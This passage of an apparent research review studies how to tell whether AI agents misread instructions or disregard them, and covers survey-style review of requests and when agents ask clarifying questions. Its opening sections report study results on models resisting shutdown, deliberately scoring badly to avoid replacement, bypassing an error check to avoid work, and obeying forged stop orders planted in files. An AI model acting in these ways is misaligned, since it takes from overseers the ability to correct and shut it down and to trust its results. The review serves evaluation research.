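DeepMind's investigation covers the first and third of the three tests for telling a misreading from inability and from disregard. Gemini complies when the instruction is spelled out, and sometimes doesn't comply with the looser version. The investigation leaves out the second test, which is to show the looser version to fresh copies of the model and ask them which instruction takes priority and whether the notice is part of the challenge.

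*If we had a misalignment warning shot* combines this kind of question with a second test. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a code library and save its changes, but the check blocked it from saving until it had fixed every existing error. In 13% of runs, it got around the check. When the researchers described the situation in the third person and asked what should be done, the model never advised leaving the errors alone, so it apparently hadn't misunderstood the job. The workarounds also became steadily rarer as the number of errors fell, which suggests the model was avoiding work.

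A similar test for shutdown would keep DeepMind's clearest wording and make the task more important, for example by leaving 30 problems unfinished instead of three, or by adding that a hospital is waiting for the answers. If the model had only been unsure which instruction took priority, it should still comply every time. If it weighs one instruction against the other, it should resist again once the task is important enough. The test needs the clear wording because, with looser wording, even a careful reader might take the task's importance as a clue to what the user wants.

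DeepMind raised the stakes for the model but not for the task, and these can have separate effects. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on decisions about themselves. When the threat was restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which the agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%. The share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. Threatening to wipe the model may therefore reveal nothing about how heavily it weighs the task.

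It would also help to test the instruction's urgency separately from its meaning. Aditya and Gerson, who investigate why models take suspicious actions, found that changing the prompt was by far their most effective way to test an explanation, but they warn that it can be hard to tell what an edit to the prompt has changed. One new version of the shutdown instruction could add urgency without adding information, and another could state the priority in a flat tone. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

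| Change | If the model misread the instruction | If the task outweighed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask fresh copies which instruction comes first | Many wrong answers | Nearly all answers right |
| Add urgency but no information | Little change | More compliance |
| State the priority in a flat tone | Full compliance, or close to it | A smaller improvement |
| State the priority, then make the task more important | Compliance stays high | Resistance returns |

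No single row is decisive. For instance, urgency might correct a misreading by persuading a model that the notice is genuine. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same kind of investigation, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action.

### Newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop orders into recordings of programming work and had seven models respond from that point. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, non-compliance averaged 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% on three sets of tasks. The rates for GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

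In runs without signatures, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of the command-line tests and Qwen in 47.5%. Fable 5 always stopped when it could check a signature, and six of the seven models failed to stop more often without signatures than with them. An agent that can't verify an order may take it for a forgery, sometimes correctly. When Biyani and colleagues planted false orders in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. Some apparent resistance is therefore probably doubt about who sent the order. But in 77% of the non-compliant responses without signatures, the agent carried on without formally postponing or refusing, so attributing the resistance to doubt is often a guess.

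The reasons agents gave when signatures were available fall under several of the diagnostic categories. In recorded conversations with real developers, 18.5% of non-compliant responses agreed to stop but selected "postpone", an error much like Gemini's failure to make the last request. A few responses treated the order as a deadline. For example, Kimi K3 appears to have misread an order to stop immediately that came with a warning that its budget was nearly used up. It wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

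Other responses look more like disregard. Depending on the tasks, 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses put the work first. In the developer conversations, 61% came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the order was genuine. Telling the agent that its task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance on all three sets, which fits DeepMind's finding that models accept shutdown when they have no task left to finish. But this result is consistent with both explanations of the conflict, because cancelling a task removes any doubt about whether it takes priority over shutdown and any reason to weigh the two.

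Zhang and colleagues report much higher rates. Across 15 models, agents resisted shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in their scenarios, a simulated person leaves the decision to the agent, and the right outcome is the one that person would choose if they knew all the facts. An agent that keeps itself running may therefore have misjudged what the person needs without misreading an order. The count also includes agents that protested and then complied. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43% of its cases. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay but accept that it can be reasonable.

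Some of their scenarios resemble the proposed test of making the task more important. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it resisted in 54%. Current models evidently respond to what a shutdown would destroy. In this case the resistance may reflect good comprehension, because few people who ask an agent to delete its memory would want to lose a clinic's records.

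Other changes alter the behaviour while leaving the instruction equally clear. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study in which Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when no other AI was present and in 31% when one was. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, an agent deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

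Ambiguous wording doesn't obviously explain either result, and self-protection seems the natural explanation of the second. Still, someone should check how the agent interpreted the information about consequences. In a similar test described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, DeepSeek R1 read documentation about what would happen if it scored too well, and often took it as an instruction to do badly.

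## Finding faults in the wording and rewriting it

When the tests point to a misreading, as they probably do for Gemini in the shutdown episodes, the wording needs to change. Google DeepMind found part of its clearer wording by noticing Gemini's mistakes. Survey researchers usually start earlier, by checking a draft question against a checklist before anyone answers it.

### Reviewing a request with a checklist

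One of the most widely used checklists is the Question Appraisal System, or QAS-99, written by Willis and Lessler at the Research Triangle Institute in 1999. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reviewer uses it to make 27 yes-or-no decisions about each question. These fall into eight steps: reading, instructions, clarity, assumptions, knowledge and memory, sensitivity, response categories, and anything else. At the clarity step, the reviewer checks for complex wording, undefined technical terms, vagueness, and an unclear time period.

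QUAID, a program that Graesser and colleagues published in 2000, automates a narrower review. It looks for features such as unfamiliar technical terms, vague words and complicated syntax, and leaves the researcher to decide what to do about them.

Most of the QAS-99 steps apply to instructions with small changes. The sensitivity step is about people's reluctance to answer truthfully. Instructions raise no closely similar problem, so the version proposed below replaces that step with one about harm that can't be undone.

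| Step | Question about the instruction | The customer request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Does any part conflict with another part, or with the developer's rules? | "Remove" may conflict with a ban on deleting records |
| Clarity: terms | Could a word cover more or less than the writer means? | "Duplicate", "customer" |
| Clarity: reference | Could a word point to more than one thing? | "It" |
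| Clarity: time | Is it clear which date or version the request is about? | Not if the folder holds several lists |
| Assumptions | Does the request take something for granted that may be false? | That duplicated rows agree on everything that matters |
| Double request | Does it ask for two things that could come apart? | Clean and send: should the agent send a list it couldn't clean? |
| Knowledge | Can the agent find everything it needs? | Nothing shows which row to keep |
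| Harm | Could a wrong reading do damage that can't be undone? | Deleted rows; customers' details sent to the wrong person |
| Output | Is it clear what the result should look like, including for cases that fit nowhere? | No |

The manager wrote 13 words, and every line of the checklist turns up a fault. Flagging too many problems is a known weakness of the method. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which reviewers using the QAS found more problems than informal expert review or cognitive interviews did. The comparison included a warning that many of these problems could be false alarms. Fixing every fault in the table would produce a page of instructions, mostly about things the agent was already doing correctly.

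The checklist is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than what to rewrite. If the agent leaves 3, 2, 2 and 3 rows on the four lists, it is matching by name and postal address, and the word to clarify is "duplicate". The checklist's line about harm is an exception. Telling the agent to keep the old file takes one sentence, and the manager should add it without waiting for a test to show that the agent sometimes destroys the file.

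### Language models as reviewers

Roberts and colleagues compared QAS-99 reviews by an expert and GPT-4 on 118 draft questions that graduate students had written for a course and already reviewed themselves. The expert, who had over 20 years' experience, flagged an average of 12.1 problems per question, the students flagged 6.3, and GPT-4 flagged 3.5. A review took the expert about 15 minutes per question and GPT-4 less than a minute.

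GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 63% of the decisions, but because it flagged so few problems, the two would have agreed on about 54% by chance. GPT-4 found 22% of the problems the expert flagged, and the students found 37%. GPT-4 was especially likely to miss questions that asked two things at once and questions with missing answer options. These correspond to the double request and the unstated output in the table above.

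The expert's verdicts can't be treated as ground truth either. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts flagged between 7.3 and 11.3 problems per question and agreed on 72% of decisions. GPT-4 and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed on 83%. A second model is a weaker check on the first than it appears, because the two may overlook the same problems.

Other studies have found that models report too many problems. Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, took 262 questions from established surveys and asked two older models to list up to five features of each that could lead people to interpret it differently. In about 15% of the decisions, the models raised a problem that a human expert hadn't, and in about 5% they missed one that the expert had raised. They called some term vague in 98% of the sets of replies, so that complaint is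 useless for telling which questions are vague. Some of the off-topic comments gave reasons people might *answer* differently, such as working in different industries, rather than interpret the question differently. These tended to come near the end of the list, and Metheney and Yehle suspect the models were filling the five places. A manager who uses a model as a reviewer should tell it that an empty list is acceptable.

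The best result comes from *LLMs for survey pretesting* (Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson, 2026), which used 20 questions with deliberate faults and seven control questions from the European Social Survey. It compared a simpler prompt asking for an expert review with three ways of having a model act out a cognitive interview. The best set-up found 75% of the known faults and raised few false alarms. If each question had one fault, that is 15 out of 20, and the true rate could be between about 51% and 91%. The result also depended heavily on the model. Structured prompts that worked well on open-weight models did badly on the one proprietary model tested, and the open-weight models were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

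Models can also stand in for respondents. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents and had it answer 22 questions new to the next year's survey. They registered the predictions before the survey went out, so the model couldn't have seen the results. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the predicted ranking was fairly close to the real one, with a correlation of 0.71. When they were ranked by how much the answers varied, the correlation was 0.31, which did not reach the threshold set in advance. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones.

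Bafna and colleagues say they tested which questions are worth including, not whether people understand them. The low correlation for variation is a reason for caution about using the simulation to test understanding, because answers often vary widely when half the respondents read a question one way and half another.

All four studies concern questions written for people, so even a perfect reviewer of those questions would only be judging how people read. A model's opinion of an instruction isn't evidence of how another model will read it, or even of how the same model will read it mid-job. The judge model that rated messages for Yang and colleagues predicted errors barely better than chance. It is more useful to have a model reviewer list possible readings of the request and, for each pair of readings, write a short customer list on which the two give different results. The manager can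 then run the request on those lists.

### Five repairs

Metheney and Yehle's codebook, a shortened version of the QAS, pairs each fault with a possible fix. A vague term needs a definition, and a question with two subjects needs splitting. For a question likely to offend, the suggested fix is not to ask it. The table below lists similar proposed fixes for instructions. Each fix can cause a new misreading.

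| Repair | Wording the manager could use | A new misreading it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Define the term | "Rows with the same email address belong to the same customer." | All rows with an empty email field count as one customer |
| State the output | "Send a file with one row for each customer." | Rows that the agent can't assign to a customer disappear |
| Rank conflicting aims | "Losing a customer is worse than leaving a duplicate." | Only rows that match in every field count as duplicates |
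| Give a borderline example | "Maria Chen and Maria Ortiz share an email address, so keep only one of them." | Only people with the same first name count as duplicates |
| Split a double request | "Clean the list and show me the result." Then, in a second message: "Send it to sales." | "It" may still mean the original list |

The evidence for these repairs is uneven. Gemini always complied with the shutdown wording that included a statement of precedence, but that wasn't the only change to the wording. Roberts and colleagues improved GPT-4's reviews on some QAS decisions by rewording those decisions as direct questions that spelled out what to look for. They also cite a study by Tao and colleagues in which a model found more flaws in survey questions when its prompt included recommendations and examples of good and bad questions.

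Examples need the most care because a model can pick up features the writer didn't mean to teach. Codex, for instance, wrote worse code after seeing examples with bugs. A case is also less useful as a test once it has been used as an example. With the two Marias in the request, list 4 only tests whether the agent can copy an answer it has been given.

### What a definition gains and costs

Survey researchers have studied definitions more closely than any other repair. In *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, Spiegelman and Conrad (2025) asked 1,014 paid online workers 12 questions about everyday matters, such as how many hours of television they had watched in the past week. Most respondents also got a definition of the main term. Television, for example, meant programmes other than films, watched on a television set at the time of broadcast.

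Some respondents saw the definition as a dense paragraph like those in government surveys, and others saw it as a few short bullet points. Other groups could play a recording of it, with or without the text. Spiegelman and Conrad didn't know how much television respondents had really watched, so they measured whether answers moved in the direction that the definition implied. For example, the definition excluded streaming, so people who applied it should have reported fewer hours. The first column of figures is in standard deviations from the average answer, and higher values mean a better fit with the definitions.

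| Definition | Fit with the definition | Answers given after enough time to read it | Median time for all 12 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.13 | Not applicable | 93 seconds |
| Dense paragraph | −0.03 | 29% | 130 seconds |
| Short bulleted lines | 0.01 | 65% | 160 seconds |
| Short lines and a short recording | 0.06 | 78% | 192 seconds |

Definitions improved the fit by a modest 0.09 to 0.19 standard deviations and took 40% to 106% more time. The gain was modest mainly because many people didn't read the definitions. With the dense paragraphs, 55% of answers to the first question came after enough time to read the text, compared with 17% of answers to the last.

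The gap between 29% and 65% exaggerates the benefit of brevity, since a shorter text takes less time to read and so makes the test easier to pass. But people given the short version also spent longer on the questions than people given the long one, which suggests that more of them did read the text. Spiegelman and Conrad changed length, layout and vocabulary together, so the study doesn't show which of these helped.

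Definitions are more useful to the manager than to a survey agency, because a model needs little computation to read them and doesn't skip paragraphs to finish sooner. But a definition only helps if it covers the point in doubt, as Schober and colleagues found when interviewers gave accurate but irrelevant explanations. A model that has processed every line may also still fail to apply one of them, which becomes more likely as the number of lines grows.

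### An experiment with rewritten messages

Yang and colleagues tested rewriting on 1,579 short factual questions that they had not used to develop the method. They gave each message to five models, measured misreading with their multiple-choice check, and measured answer quality in separate calls.

Another model wrote four versions of each message. For the generic rewrite, it was only asked to make the message clearer. For the guided rewrite, it also received a list of features associated with errors in earlier data, such as not stating the desired output. A formula based on those features then determined which version to send. In both cases, a separate check removed versions that changed the task, such as by changing its scope or conditions. The figures are averages over the five models.

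| Message | Errors on the multiple-choice check | Wrong answers to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.16% | 59.33% |
| Generic rewrite | 3.85% | 58.15% |
| Guided rewrite | 2.31% | 58.33% |

The guided rewrite cut errors on the check by 44%. Nearly all of this reduction came from adding a line that states the expected output, such as an instruction to give the name of the thing asked for. Of the messages that the guided method changed, 97% kept the original question and added such a line, while 95% of the generic rewrites left the output unstated. When Yang and colleagues dropped the rest of the method and just added an output line to every question, three of the models made errors in 2.47% of checks on a larger set of questions.

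Knowing which model would receive the message made almost no difference, because the same repair suited all of them. The repair lowered the error rate by 4.96 points for Nemotron and 2.62 for Mistral, but by less than 0.7 for the other three, which already made few errors.

Wrong answers fell by only one point. This is roughly what we should expect. The guided rewrite removed 1.85 errors per 100 checks, and the models answered only about 41% of the questions correctly. If every removed error was a real misreading that had led to a wrong answer, the gain would be about

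1.85 × 0.41 ≈ 0.8 points

because most of the questions were too hard for the models even when they read them as intended. But the match between 0.8 and 1.0 may be a coincidence. The generic rewrite removed only 0.31 errors per 100 checks and yet lowered wrong answers by 1.18 points, so the two measures don't move together, and the better answers may owe little to fewer misreadings.

The output line might also help a model pass the check without changing how it reads the question when answering it. In the check, the model usually had to say whether the message was a request for a particular thing or a category of thing, and the added line nearly gives the answer. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by barring words such as "kind" and "category" from the rewrites. They also examined the models' actual answers in a follow-up with four models and 6,632 message-model pairs. The number of answers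 that addressed the wrong task fell from 63 to 34 when the full method chose the message. The repair seems to be real, but the problem it fixed affected about one answer in a hundred.

Its value to someone else depends on how often their model misreads the request and how well it does the job otherwise. In the invented example about the customer list, the agent misread the request in about 35% of runs and succeeded in 95% of those it read correctly. A repair that removed 44% of those misreadings would gain

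0.44 × 35 × 0.95 ≈ 15 points

which is well worth one extra line.

### How much to write down

Even if adding one line from the key helps, putting the whole key in the prompt can lower performance. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, built an automatic check for each, and gave models prompts that stated only some of them. Models often met the unstated requirements, but they did so inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. Stating every requirement in a single prompt also lowered performance, which the paper attributes to the models' limited ability to follow long, complex instructions.

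Part of the difficulty with long lists is arithmetic, as it was with Dong and colleagues' sets of ten prompts. A model that meets each of 20 requirements in 98% of runs, independently of the others, meets all 20 in only about 67% of runs. If a result must meet every requirement, failures will rise as the list grows, even if the model meets each requirement as often as before. *What Prompts Don't Say* reports a more worrying effect, in which adding requirements made models worse at following instructions. Models have improved since, so the point at which a list becomes too long has probably moved, and each user has to find it by testing.

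Automatic rewriting doesn't make up for missing information. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) applied two prompt optimisers, programs that search for wording that scores better, to incomplete requests. The results still fell well short of those for fully specified requests. This is unsurprising, since trying different wordings can't reveal that the manager prefers the latest row unless the data used in the search shows it.

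Guidelines for the person writing the request worked better. The same study developed task-specific guidelines on what a prompt should include, and prompts that followed them raised performance by an average of 15.5% to 81.7%. When the model attempted an answer, it did nearly as well as with a fully specified prompt. The researchers left out this comparison for one set of programming tasks because the supposedly complete specifications had gaps too. They also checked that the better prompts weren't just giving away more of the answer.

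For the customer list, a sensible rule is to state only what the agent gets wrong or can't find out. The agent can't find out which row to keep, so the request should include that. If it has kept the same columns in all 100 runs, the request doesn't need to mention columns. The column requirement should stay in the key, though, so that the manager notices if an updated model starts dropping a column.

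### Rewriting and retesting

Suppose the agent has been matching rows by name and postal address, and the manager adds the definition "Rows with the same email address belong to the same customer." On the four lists, the agent now leaves 3, 2, 3 and 2 rows in nearly every run, which are the numbers in the key. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the definition works, because the manager wrote it with those lists in mind, so the manager writes three new lists, each with three rows.

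| New list | Key | Result with the definition |
|---|---|---|
| A couple with different first names and one email address, and one unrelated customer | 2 | 2 |
| Two branches of a firm with separate email addresses, and one unrelated customer | 3 | 3 |
| Two unrelated customers with no email address, and one who has one | 3 | 2 |

The last list reveals a misreading that the repair created. The agent treated two empty fields as the same email address and deleted a customer. Under the old wording it compared names and postal addresses, so it would have kept both customers. Whether two blanks are "the same email address" is a complicated mapping that arose only when the manager put those words into the request. The first four lists couldn't have exposed the problem because every row in them had an email address.

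The manager adds a second sentence: "Keep every row that has no email address, and tell me how many there are." The manager then has to rerun all seven lists, since the new sentence could break something that worked before. The manager also needs at least one fresh list with blanks, because the old one influenced the new wording.

Fresh cases matter even more when the manager tries many wordings and keeps the best. Suppose ten versions all succeed in 80% of runs, and the manager tries each one 20 times. The chance that a given version succeeds 19 or 20 times is about 7%, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is

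1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

The manager would then have an even chance of adopting a wording that seems to work at least 95% of the time but is no better than the others. Testing the winning wording again on new lists corrects this. Yang and colleagues took a similar precaution by settling every message and the whole analysis before they looked at any results.

After two or three rounds of rewriting, the remaining failures may not be misreadings. If the request plainly forbids merging rows with blank addresses and the agent still merges them, the manager should check the command that compares the fields before adding another sentence to the request.

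## Letting the model ask

No request settles every case in advance. Some cases come to light only when the agent opens the file, and each sentence that settles one adds words that may be unclear in other cases, as "the same email address" was for rows with no address. Writing more doesn't solve this. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, collected 163 requests to repair or extend real programs. The requests averaged about 300 words but still left out an average of 4.5 points that the programmer had to get right. One asked for a fix to the way a program imports tab-separated files, without mentioning that comma-separated files had to keep working as before. Zhou and colleagues identified these points partly from the finished code, so some may look more necessary in hindsight than they did beforehand.

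An agent that reaches such a case can act on its best guess, ask when it is unsure, or act and state how it interpreted the instruction so that the manager can correct it.

The last two policies resemble two kinds of survey interview. An agent that asks when unsure is like a respondent who gets an explanation only on request. An agent that states its reading lets the manager step in without being asked, like an interviewer who may explain a term whether or not the respondent asks. Schober and colleagues got their most accurate answers with this second kind of interview.

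### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected loss that the answer avoids is greater than the cost of asking. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of a question that settles the matter. The agent should ask if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent reaches the two Marias and there is a 20% chance that its reading is wrong. The manager would need 50 minutes to sort out a wrong list with sales, so guessing loses 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes on average. Answering a question takes the manager 3 minutes, so asking saves an average of 7 minutes. With these times, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 3/50, or 6%.

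A question is worth less if the answer may not settle the matter. If the manager's reply would clear things up only a quarter of the time, asking saves an average of 2.5 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to ask.

Stating the reading can be cheaper still, provided the manager can undo the work. Suppose the agent keeps the old file, leaves the email to sales as a draft, and explains what it treated as a duplicate. The manager needs 1 minute to read this, spots a wrong reading nine times out of ten, and then needs 5 minutes to put it right. The expected cost is

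1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50) = 2.9 minutes

If the agent has already sent the email, the explanation comes too late to prevent the loss, and the manager has also spent a minute reading it.

| Policy | Expected cost if the manager can undo the work | Expected cost if nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and say nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Ask first | 3 | 3 |
| Go ahead and state the reading | 2.9 | 11 |

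The result for stating the reading also depends on the manager being attentive. If the manager notices only half of the wrong readings, the time spent rises from 2.9 to 6.5 minutes, and asking is clearly better.

Irreversible actions also tend to do more damage. If the agent deletes rows from the only copy of the list and rebuilding it would take 500 minutes, the break-even chance of error falls from 6% to 0.6%. The agent should then ask even when it is 99% sure.

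All of this assumes the agent has a reasonable estimate of *p*. That estimate should depend on who is giving the instruction, because some people leave out only what is obvious and others leave out things nobody could guess.

### An experiment with two speakers

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models adjust to differences between speakers. The models built structures from coloured blocks, following instructions from two speakers. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out either the colour or the number of blocks. The natural guess, that the missing detail matched whatever the model had built last, was always right for one speaker but right in only 4 of the 12 cases for the other. After every attempt, the model received feedback on what the speaker had wanted.

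In the first part of the experiment, models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In the second, run in separate sessions, they could ask one question per structure and always got a correct answer. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

A wrong structure therefore scores 20 points less than a right one, and asking a question raises the expected score when the chance of error is above 25%. The best policy is never to ask with the reliable speaker, but to ask about every gap with the unreliable one, because the natural guess is then wrong two times out of three. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures and the scoring rules.

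| Model | Drop in confidence with the unreliable speaker | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

A model that knew from the start which speaker to trust, and made no mistakes, would score 340 points. GPT-5.1 adjusted its confidence the most but asked almost no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap. It built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but ended with fewer points, because half of its questions were to a speaker whose meaning it could have inferred.

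Doubt about a speaker didn't reliably lead to useful questions. The comparison isn't exact, because asking a model to rate its confidence may produce doubts it wouldn't otherwise have. But GPT-5.1 still didn't ask in the sessions where it could, even after seeing its guesses fail repeatedly. In a pilot with no penalty for asking, models asked about almost every gap, so a penalty does affect whether they ask, though the person they were dealing with had much less effect.

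People did better in an earlier version of the task, although they got no reply to their questions. The 40 who asked anything did so in 37.1% of attempts with the unreliable speaker and 27.5% with the reliable one. Afterwards, the models also incorrectly described the unreliable speaker as leaving things out more often, when both speakers did so equally often.

### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* measured how often agents ask questions during ordinary computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory. It tested five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 series on 48 tasks, running each model in four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

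Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they used the same agent's success rate with full instructions. This estimate is generous, since the answer to a question about one point would rarely supply all the missing information.

| What was wrong with the instructions | Runs with a question | Success observed | Estimated success with answers |
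|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unclear | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background unclear | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Background missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint unclear | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal to work towards. They asked least often when a rule was missing and they could finish without it, which was also where not asking did the most harm. The rate also varied by harness, with agents asking in 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

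*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that build websites asked even fewer questions. At each step, an agent could ask the user a question, write code, inspect the page or submit the result. The researchers created 404 tasks by rewriting 101 full descriptions in the style of four kinds of user: one who says very little, one who rambles, one who talks in impressions, and one who contradicts themselves. A simulated user answered only what the agent asked.

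The best of nine models, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. It asked about one question per hundred tasks and added unrequested elements in 62.4% of tasks. The older GPT-4.1 asked about one question for every two tasks, added unrequested elements in 31.7% of tasks, and met 34.3% of the requirements. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents treat incomplete requests as complete. The figures support this, but a lack of questions explains only part of the low scores. Even when users buried what they wanted in irrelevant talk rather than leaving details out, Qwen3.6-Plus met only 53.7% of the requirements, compared with 26.5% when users left details out.

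In data science, an agent can misread a request and still produce work that looks professional. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) used 51 tasks in which an agent has to predict one column of a table. One originally asked for the number of bicycles hired. The researchers gave that column a meaningless name, added a decoy column with a similar name and the same spread of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the data reliably showed which column they meant.

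Five models, from GPT-5.4 Nano to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. Random guessing would give roughly the same error rate, so the rate is a poor measure of the models' abilities, but it is important that they guessed. When they could ask one question of a model that knew the answer, errors fell to between 2% and 24%.

Stoisser and colleagues also compared a prompt that encouraged questions with one that discouraged them. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous cases on these tasks and in none of the clear ones. But in another 61 tasks, where the request didn't reveal how the result would be scored, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of cases with the same prompt, and the two GPT-5.4 models never asked. The encouraging prompt led to needless questions. On clear versions of the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's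 questions were about style. No combination of model and prompt worked well on both sets of tasks.

Models look better when tested on the quality of their questions rather than on whether they ask. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) told eleven coding agents to ask questions, so the test doesn't show whether the agents would ask unprompted. They made 2,250 unclear problems from 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Over a conversation, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0%, while the older CodeLlama-70B recovered 38.5%.

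Vague terms seemed to be the hardest kind of gap. When GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions, it succeeded on 6.7% of problems with a vague term, 9.8% with a missing goal and 10.4% with a missing condition. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but most agents also needed more turns to clear up vague terms. If the pattern is real, models may have particular trouble with words like "duplicate", which look ordinary but are vague.

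None of these benchmarks covers OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so it's unclear how well the strongest current models decide when to ask. Among the models tested, newer or larger ones didn't clearly do better. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong column more often than GPT-5.4 Nano. Zhou and colleagues tested how well models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, work out unstated requirements without asking. Failure to work out a requirement was the main fault in 24.5% to 46% of all runs, depending on the set-up.

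### Asking at the right time

A question loses value as the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, start from the theory of the value of information, a branch of decision theory that goes back to the 1950s. Let *C* be the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If nobody can undo those actions, then

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*)

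In the example of the two Marias, an answer at the start saves an expected 10 minutes. Once 70% of the agent's actions are deletions based on its guess, an answer can save at most 3 minutes, which is as long as the question takes.

To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and then supplied it at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked. They used 84 incomplete tasks and four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The figures below show the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The column headings show how far the agent had got when the information was supplied, relative to the usual length of a run with full instructions.

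| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with tools | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input data, short tasks with tools | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input data, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

In the short tasks, learning the goal early helped nearly as much as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support their general claim that an answer in the second half of a run is worse than none. In code repair, even an answer 90% of the way through was much better than none, and in the short tasks, the drop from 33% to 25% amounts to about two cases out of 28.

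The researchers then let three of the models choose whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the short tasks, an answer about the goal helped little by that point, but these sessions used longer office tasks, in which the timing of such answers had no clear effect. Asking more often did not guarantee success, as GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%.

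For the customer list, asking early should mean asking after the agent has read both files but before its first deletion. Last month's list would show it what counts as a duplicate, so it doesn't need to ask about that. Reading the files changes nothing, so the agent can collect all the doubtful rows and ask about them together, which also interrupts the manager less often. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5-Coder tended to combine its questions and needed an average of 1.5 turns to clear up a missing condition. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4 turns because it tended to ask one question and wait for the answer before finding that it needed another.

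### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to question the user before a separate coding agent starts work. They first studied which missing details most reduce the agent's success. Hiding parts of bug reports cut its success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to reduce it most, although the estimates for the different kinds of detail overlapped.

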